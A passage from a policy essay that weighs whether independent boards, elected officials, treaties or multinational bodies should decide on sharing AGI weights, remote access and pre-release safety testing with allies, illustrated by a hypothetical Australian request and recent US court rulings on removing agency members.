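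### Reversibility, bargaining and distribution

None of the three theories treats reversibility as a separate condition, although it helps to explain what legislatures have delegated. A state cannot take back model weights it has shared, but it can end future remote access and safety testing.

Irreversible harm may also appear late, which complicates the case for politicians. Alesina and Tabellini suggest that an official can be blamed for a short-sighted decision for the rest of his career, whereas voters may have moved on to other issues before they would blame a politician. On this reasoning, board members would be more careful with model weights than a President in his last year. This is hard to rely on, because a lost reputation is a small penalty compared with the possible damage, and each member could blame the others. Voters could not undo the transfer in either case, so who decides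 matters less here than how many people have to agree beforehand.

Diplomats would want to bargain with weights more than with remote access or access for safety testers. Alesina and Tabellini think politicians are better at combining policies in this way, and a board with a fixed mission could not do it at all. Remote access can also form part of a bargain when it covers a whole country, as in the American deal with the United Arab Emirates, but a single hospital's subscription is rarely worth a diplomat's time. Governments could also bargain over safety testers' access, for example by asking to test the other country's models in return. A board could make this bargain because both sides of it concern safety testing.

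Giving an ally the weights could also cause large gains and losses at home. The ally's companies could compete with the American developer, whose shareholders and workers would lose, while exporters in other industries might gain from whatever the ally offered in return. In the multiple-task model, a politician compensates losers because he needs their votes, but an official whose mission is to maximise total output does not. However, Alesina and Tabellini also show how politicians can exploit a minority. With three voters, a politician divides everything between two and gives the third nothing. Individual subscriptions and safety tests involve much smaller gains and losses, so this test for delegation counts mainly against delegating decisions on weights and on access for whole countries.

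The table scores each kind of sharing on these six tests. "Yes" favours an independent body.

| Test | Model weights | Remote access | Pre-release safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law can state the goal and legislators can measure success | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Public preferences are settled | No, except perhaps for a very close ally | For ordinary customers in friendly countries | On the aim, less so on the partners |
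| Expertise decides the matter | Only on security | On misuse, but not on which countries to trust | Mostly |
| The giver can reverse an error | No | For future use | For future access |
| Diplomats do not need it for other bargains | No | For single sales | Mostly |
| Gains and losses between groups are small | No | For single sales | Yes |

These scores are rough, but changing any one of them would not close the gap between the columns. In his slides, Tucker calls political control "sensible" for a task that cannot meet his principles, but a missed chance to improve welfare for a task that could. Sharing weights cannot meet the principles. Safety testing and single sales of remote access might be able to, but only if they also involve a problem of credible commitment.

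### The case for a promise that politicians cannot break

Suppose Canada is deciding whether to run its tax and hospital systems on an American AGI over a network. The change would take five years and cost a lot to undo. The American government wants the fees and the influence, so it promises steady access. Once Canada has switched, a later President could threaten to cut off access during a dispute over timber. Canadian officials can foresee this, so they buy less or pay for a weaker system of their own. Both countries end up worse off, even if the President who made the promise meant to keep it.

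Economists call this time inconsistency. A government that promises low inflation is similarly tempted, because it can gain from a burst of inflation after employers and unions have agreed wages. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The equivalent for AGI would be a board that cares about security and reliable supply and has no interest in timber. Allies have had good reason to want such protection since June 2026, when a letter from one cabinet secretary led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide.

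Another argument for insulation is that a government that sells access to AGI can announce the investment or revenue before the next election, while the harm from a leak may come years later. Alesina and Tabellini expect politicians to put too much effort into policies with quick, visible benefits when voters can't observe everything they do. The 25 per cent that the US government arranged to collect on Nvidia's H200 sales to China is one such benefit, though it doesn't show that the sales were a mistake.

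AI companies also have a lot of money at stake. In Alesina and Tabellini's model of lobbying, an interest group can influence politicians legally through campaign contributions but has to bribe officials. Officials are therefore harder to capture where courts punish bribery effectively. Alesina and Tabellini concede that companies can still offer officials well-paid jobs after they leave office.

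The commitment argument applies least to weights that an ally has already received. Handing over the weights is itself a credible commitment, because the supplier can't take them back. The ally would still depend on promises about later versions, and a copy of an old model might lose much of its value within a year. The argument conflicts with the main reason to prefer remote access, which is that the supplier can cut it off. A promise of access in all circumstances would remove this protection. The ally needs a narrower promise that the supplier will not end access for reasons unrelated to security.

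A board could help with the narrower promise by deciding whether a claimed security reason is genuine. It could do the same for foreign safety testers, such as the British institute whose early access the administration reportedly interrupted in September 2026.

### Replies to the commitment argument

A later legislature can rewrite an independent board's mandate or abolish the board. In the United States, the President may also be able to override it. *Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets him dismiss its members, and he could block exports under the emergency economic powers that Congress has given him. Canada would therefore be relying on a promise that an American statute only partly protected.

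Supporters can reply that commitment is a matter of degree. A secretary can sign a letter in a day, but abolishing a board takes a vote in both houses, and an ally could use the extra months to find another supplier. This is a fair point where the law protects the board's members from removal, but it is much weaker where the President can replace them quickly.

A treaty may bind the United States better than an independent board would, because it would give Canada a right under international law, whereas a board's mandate is a domestic statute that Canada has no part in writing. The two governments could list the permitted reasons for ending access and agree on a notice period, like the year's notice NATO requires from members that leave. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties, and a later statute can override one in American courts. But the 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain has lasted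 for 68 years without an independent board. A treaty also keeps elected officials in charge of the original decision, so it can provide much of the credibility a board would without violating premise 2.

Some critics doubt that independent bodies plan for the long term. European institutions such as the Commission and the European Central Bank have long claimed that insulation from national politics lets them pursue long-term goals. *The crisis of long-termism* argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated now that they govern from one emergency to the next. An AGI board would have the same difficulty, because a new model could make its policy outdated within a few months. If the board then made exceptions, allies would have to guess what it would do, as they now do with the President.

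The most serious objection is that a body that cannot bargain weakens diplomacy. If the board would never cut Canada off over timber, the President can neither threaten to do so nor offer better access as a reward. But the promise of access is valuable because the President cannot make that threat. A government cannot use the same access both as leverage over Canada and as a supply Canada can depend on. Experts have no special standing to decide which a country should want, so elected officials should make that choice. They have a reason to delegate decisions on individual interruptions only if they choose dependable supply.

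### Actual governments and actual agencies

A supporter of an independent body may also answer that voters have little real control over foreign policy. Only one of the main American decisions on foreign access to AI since 2025 was clearly President Trump's own, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. Tucker writes in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that Congress has powerful incentives to delegate without setting clear goals.

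Vague instructions from Congress would damage a board at least as much as a ministry. A Congress that gave them to the Secretary of Commerce would probably give them to a board too, and a President could not correct the board's interpretation unless the law let him.

In practice, agencies are also less independent than they look in theory. Money and Banking notes that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, usually resigns when a new President takes office, and that Congress can influence the commission through its annual budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has its own funding, but after the 2016 election the President's budget director became its acting head and the bureau changed course sharply. Sweden's arms export agency approved exports to Turkey after the government had promised to adapt its rules.

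Studies that compare real politicians with real officials are more useful than idealized accounts of either, and Alesina and Tabellini cite two. In India, a non-political Finance Commission and a Planning Commission that included politicians both distributed money among the states. Alesina and Tabellini report that the economist Stuti Khemani found the Finance Commission's payments more consistent with fairness between states. But the Finance Commission could apply criteria set in advance by law, such as relative poverty, whereas nobody has comparable criteria for deciding which state should have AGI weights.

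The other study, by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, found that elected regulators in American states tended to keep electricity prices lower than appointed ones. Alesina and Tabellini suspect that the lower prices reduced investment, which would make this an example of short-term thinking. Alternatively, the elected regulators may have given voters what they wanted.

In past decisions about foreign states, elected governments have corrected themselves faster than independent agencies, but agencies have been better at giving reasons. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days but never published its criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its reasons for refusing uranium to India in 1980, including its members' separate opinions. A board's mistake might last for years if reversing it required a new statute. Congress,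 for example, took until the end of 2012 to undo most of its 1998 restrictions on satellite exports.

Weak elected control is therefore a good reason to strengthen that control, but a poor reason to give an independent board the final decision on AGI weights. Majone (1998) made a parallel argument about European regulators in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, where he proposed to remedy their lack of democratic legitimacy with better accountability rather than more political control. A legislature could apply the same remedy to ministers by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to publish criteria for cutting off an ally and explain each use of them, while leaving the decision with him.

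## Ways to divide the decision between experts and elected officials

Sharing model weights fails most of the tests for delegation, but specialists can answer some of the questions a transfer raises better than ministers can. A legislature can give those questions to an independent body and leave the rest to elected officials. The arrangements differ most in what happens when the body and the officials disagree.

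### A request from Australia

Imagine that an American company has built an AGI system that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and Australia's government asks for the weights. Its defence ministry wants to run the system in its own data centre near Canberra to find weaknesses in Australian networks and, in a war, to attack an enemy's.

The US government first needs some facts, such as whether thieves could steal the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, defined for AI developers. A site at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but keeping out a foreign state requires security at the top of the scale. No AI company had reached the third level when Belfield wrote. Inspectors could test the Canberra site by trying to break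 in. They should also test the American company's own site, because if it is no safer than the Canberra site, the transfer gives thieves a second target but not an easier one.

The government also needs to know whether it could verify how Australia uses the system. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that inspectors verifying how chips are used would at first need continuous physical access to them. Australian generals may not want foreign inspectors in the building where they plan attacks. The inspectors would begin by checking whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, but this would not reveal whose networks the model was attacking.

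Estimates of risk are less certain than these facts. Suppose engineers put the chance of theft at 5 per cent a year. If the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. It would be about 14 per cent if the yearly risk were 3 per cent, and 34 per cent if it were 8 per cent.

Engineers have no special authority on whether a 23 per cent risk is acceptable, because that depends on what Americans would gain from a stronger Australia. But they could still influence the decision through the annual risk they estimate. If a statute banned transfers with a five-year risk above 20 per cent, an engineer who estimated 5 per cent a year would block this transfer and one who estimated 3 per cent would allow it, though both might have good grounds for their estimates.

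The remaining questions are political. The government must decide how much the alliance is worth and what to ask for in return, such as more berths for American submarines. It must also consider China, which might restrict trade with Australia or give a similar system to one of its own partners. Intelligence analysts can forecast China's response, but elected officials have to decide whether to risk it.

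### Five designs

Suppose an independent body has inspected the data centre and found that its security would keep out criminals but not a determined foreign state. The President wants to approve the transfer anyway because Australia has offered the submarine berths.

| Design | Who can refuse | Who can approve | Who answers to voters | How a disagreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice | The President | The President | The President | The President decides |
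| Certificate | The body or the President | The President, once the body has certified the site | The President for any transfer; Congress for the body's power to refuse | No transfer, unless Australia fixes the problem or Congress changes the law |
| Decision with override | The body, then the President | The body, then the President | The President, if he has to sign or explain | The President reverses the body in writing, or its decision stands |
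| Legislature's rules | The body, if the request breaks a rule | The body, if the request meets every rule | Congress, for the rules | Congress amends the rules, or a court interprets them |
| Full delegation | The body | The body | Congress, for creating the body | The body's members vote, and only a new law can reverse them |

If the body could only publish advice, the President could still send the weights, but voters could read the body's warning. A full public report would show thieves where the data centre was weak, so the body could publish only its conclusion and give the details to committees of Congress. If the President had to wait for the report, the body would also need a deadline, because otherwise it could block a transfer by never finishing the report.

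With a certificate, the weights would stay in the United States until Australia improved its security and passed a second inspection. The President would keep his bargaining power, because he could still refuse a certified site if Australia withdrew its offer of berths. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licences and certificates for releasing AI models in general. One of its examples is the nuclear regulator, which requires one permit to build a power station and another to operate it. A body certifying AGI sites could likewise review the plans before Australia paid for the building and inspect the finished site before any weights arrived.

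The certificate should cover only security and verification. Judging whether Australia would keep a promise not to pass on the weights depends on how far one trusts its government, though it may look like a security question. The nuclear commissioners faced the same difficulty with India's promises in 1980. A body that certified promises would be conducting foreign policy, so the law should leave that judgement to the President.

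If the body made the decision and the President could override it, he could reverse a refusal by giving his reasons in writing, as Carter did when he sent uranium to India. The law should require him to answer each of the body's findings, since he could otherwise only cite the national interest. It must also say what happens if the body approves a request and the President does nothing. If his silence counted as consent, the weights would leave the country without any elected official having agreed, and he could blame the body if thieves took them. The US Supreme Court warned in *Trump v. Slaughter*, quoting an earlier case, that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". The law should therefore require the President's signature before weights are shared.

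Under rules set by Congress, the body would check the request against fixed requirements, which might include a list of eligible countries, a minimum security level and inspections. Australia's data centre would fail on security, and the President could not override the rejection. It would be more troubling if the site passed, because the body would have to approve the transfer even if Australians had just elected a government that planned to close American bases. The President also could not ask for submarine berths in return, because Australia would already qualify for the weights. Congress could let him suspend a country from the list, which would restore political control if circumstances changed in ways the rules did not anticipate. Fixed rules are better suited to remote access for ordinary customers than to transfers of weights.

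Full delegation would let the body weigh the risk of theft against the value of the alliance. It might do this sensibly, but it would be deciding how much danger Americans should accept for Australia's sake. It also could not demand the berths or give Australia anything else it wanted. The President could probably still stop a transfer with his emergency powers over exports. Congress would have to remove those powers before the body could send weights abroad against his wishes, and the country would then have the two separate commands that Locke feared.

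### Blocking a transfer and making one

If a body can only withhold a certificate, it can block the transfer to Australia, but an elected official must still approve any transfer, so voters know whom to hold responsible. If the body wrongly refuses, the weights stay in the United States, and this President or the next can reconsider the request once Australia has improved the site. No later government can undo a transfer that was wrongly approved. Even among elected officials, democracies often make it easier to block a serious commitment than to make one. For example, 34 senators can stop a treaty that the President and the other 66 support.

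Requiring both the President and the independent body to approve a request means that more safe requests are refused. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which every reviewer must approve a project with organisations in which any one reviewer can. Suppose the President would approve 20 per cent of dangerous requests and refuse 10 per cent of safe ones, while the body would approve 30 per cent of dangerous requests and refuse 20 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve would let through 6 per cent of dangerous requests and block 28 per cent of safe ones. Letting either approve alone would let through 44 per cent of dangerous requests and block 2 per cent of safe ones.

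| Whose approval is enough | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The President's alone | 20% | 10% |
| The body's alone | 30% | 20% |
| Both together | 6% | 28% |
| Either one's | 44% | 2% |

These numbers are invented, and they assume a body that makes more mistakes than the President. Even so, requiring its approval as well as his cuts the share of dangerous requests that succeed from 20 to 6 per cent. Whether this is worth the extra refusals depends on how common and how harmful dangerous requests are. If half of all requests are dangerous, requiring both approvals is better as long as a dangerous transfer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. If only one in ten is dangerous, it must do about 12 times as much harm. The harm from a stolen cyber weapon could easily be that large, but the harm from wrongly approving a hospital's subscription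 might not be. In practice the body and the President would rely on much of the same intelligence and would share some mistakes, so the second approval would catch fewer errors than it does in the table.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a state-run AGI project also makes stopping easier than going ahead. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, while moving to the next stage of development would require a positive case that it was safe. Unlike such a pause, however, a refusal to share weights singles out a foreign state.

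A refusal becomes a foreign-policy act when it changes relations with a particular country and a later approval cannot repair the damage. If Australia were under attack, a six-month delay could decide the outcome. If the United States had promised by treaty to share the weights, refusing a certificate could breach that treaty. A body that certified a British data centre but rejected an equally secure Australian one would be favouring one ally over another. Repeated refusals might also lead Australia to build its own system, much as Britain built its own atomic bomb after Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946.

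The same is true of interrupting an ally's existing access. Suppose Australia uses the system remotely and the body orders the company to disconnect Australia. The body would be using its own authority to end access that an elected government agreed to and that Australia has come to rely on. Dutch judges similarly stopped an established supply when they banned supplying fighter-jet parts to Israel.

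Legislators can limit these effects. They can require the body to apply the same published criteria to every country and to tell a rejected applicant what it must change. They can let the President and Congress jointly waive the certificate in wartime. If the body can interrupt existing access in an emergency, the law could end each interruption after two weeks unless the President confirms it. Specialists would then have time to stop an attack, while the President would decide whether to risk an alliance by cutting off access for longer.

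### What American law now permits

Congress would probably need to pass a new statute to create a binding certificate. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably does not cover model weights, which would remove one likely objection to licensing them. They also advise regulators to state exactly what an AI company is entitled to and when the entitlement begins, because the government must follow a fair procedure before taking it away. They worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

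Protecting the body's members from dismissal is harder. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. The statute forbade dismissal for that reason, and the Supreme Court had upheld the statute in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the same commission.

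In *Trump v. Slaughter* the US Supreme Court overruled whatever remained of that precedent. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The commission did so by issuing binding rules, deciding cases itself and suing companies in federal court.

A board that refused to let an American company send weights to Australia would also be carrying out such a mandate, so the President could almost certainly dismiss its members. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) points out that the President can now threaten dismissal to make independent agencies submit major regulations to the White House budget office for review.

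On the same day, the Supreme Court recognised an exception in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), voting five to four to uphold the protection of Federal Reserve governors. The majority's main reason was that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition begun by the national banks that Congress founded in 1791 and 1816. Congress kept both banks largely free from presidential control because people would not trust a currency that politicians could manipulate.

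The majority required a hearing before any dismissal and held that courts can review the President's reasons and keep the governor in office while the case continues. It did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to dismiss Lisa Cook.

A board that ruled on AGI exports would have trouble claiming the same exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that courts may look for a precedent from the founding era before allowing another. The early precedents on exports weigh against such a board, because the 1794 and 1795 laws that Justice Thomas cited in the tariff case gave control over shipping and arms exports to the President himself.

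Congress still has some ways to make a body independent. In *Slaughter* the majority distinguished executive power from powers to investigate and inform that help Congress to legislate. Congress could therefore set up an advisory body within the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the President cannot dismiss. American law would protect this body more strongly than one with the power to decide. The justices also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. A tribunal that heard appeals from companies might qualify for this protection.

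Procedural rules can replace some of the protection against removal that a decision-making body has lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, a supermajority vote, or Senate approval of each appointment.

Suppose a board has five members, cannot act with fewer than four, and needs four votes to issue a certificate. Three members vote to certify the Canberra site and two vote against, so Australia does not get its certificate. The President dismisses the two opponents. The other three support the transfer, but they cannot act until the Senate confirms at least one new member. A friendly Senate might do this within weeks, while a hostile one could refuse.

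These rules would make it harder for a President to force a transfer, but they would not enable a board to make one against his wishes. Even if the law let the board decide alone and all five members voted to send the weights, he could dismiss two of them before the vote took effect, leaving the board unable to act. After *Slaughter*, Congress can therefore give a board a fairly durable power to block transfers, but not to make them. The rules would also slow every approval, including those everyone wanted.

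Congress should also plan for the possibility that the courts strike down the board members' protection from dismissal. When the Supreme Court strikes down such a protection, it usually leaves the rest of the statute in force. A board designed to be neutral would then keep all its powers but answer to the President. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that taking such powers back may require enough votes to override a veto. To avoid this, the statute could end the board's power to approve transfers if its members lose their protection. Congress included this kind of fallback in a 1985 budget law, and it took effect when the Supreme Court struck down part of the law the following year.

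### Bodies run by several states

The United States and its allies could also share the decision. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership in which companies and allied governments train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate and secure than a project run by a single country or by large technology companies.

If Australia joined, it would negotiate its access as a partner before the system existed. The partners could agree on tiers, in which governments that helped build and guard the sites would get the model weights and later members would get remote access. The governments that negotiated the founding agreement would then have chosen most of the recipients, but they would still have to decide whom to admit later and who could move up a tier.

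Belfield would instead have an international agency certify how each country regulates frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. International inspectors could thus block countries much as the American certificate body could. The agency would also promote research and access to AI, which could make it reluctant to fail an applicant. Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

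Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with the opposite aim of stopping anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until it is safe. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so it can change the terms quickly.

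The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, so a new system like the one Australia wants would probably be illegal. Existing models could stay in use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, so the Canberra data centre would have to be monitored. Australia would have no vote on these rules unless the council admitted it, and China would have a say in what an American ally could run. American voters could replace the President who instructed their delegate, but they would have no influence over China's delegate.

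Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, offers a precedent for sharing a strategic technology. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964. An American company, Comsat, represented the United States and at first held about 61 per cent of the votes. Comsat could block any important decision, but to pass one it needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, and every state had one vote in a separate assembly.

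Intelsat's founding agreements opened membership to any state that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, so its board did not pick the recipients. The Soviet Union qualified but set up a rival network and joined only in 1991. Intelsat owned the satellites and members used their capacity, so it is a better model for giving states remote access to AGI than for giving them the weights. Open membership was easier to accept for telephone calls and television than it would be for a system that can attack computer networks.

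National ratification answers the democratic objection to a joint body only for decisions made in the treaty. Legislators who ratify a treaty that names Australia as a recipient and sets the security conditions have agreed to that transfer. If the treaty instead creates a council that can add recipients later, they have agreed to the council but not to its choices. An American delegate who takes instructions from the President would still meet Chief Justice Roberts's test of accountability, as long as the council needs that delegate's consent. Majority voting would end that accountability, because other governments could send American weights to a country that the United States had voted to refuse.

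NATO requires every member to ratify the admission of each new one. Sweden waited from May 2022 to March 2024 to join, mainly because Turkey and Hungary delayed ratification. A joint AGI body that worked this way would keep elected governments in control of which countries receive AGI, but a similar delay could leave an applicant with an outdated system. The members could instead ratify each recipient country once and let their delegates decide which later systems it receives. The state whose company built a system could veto sharing it.
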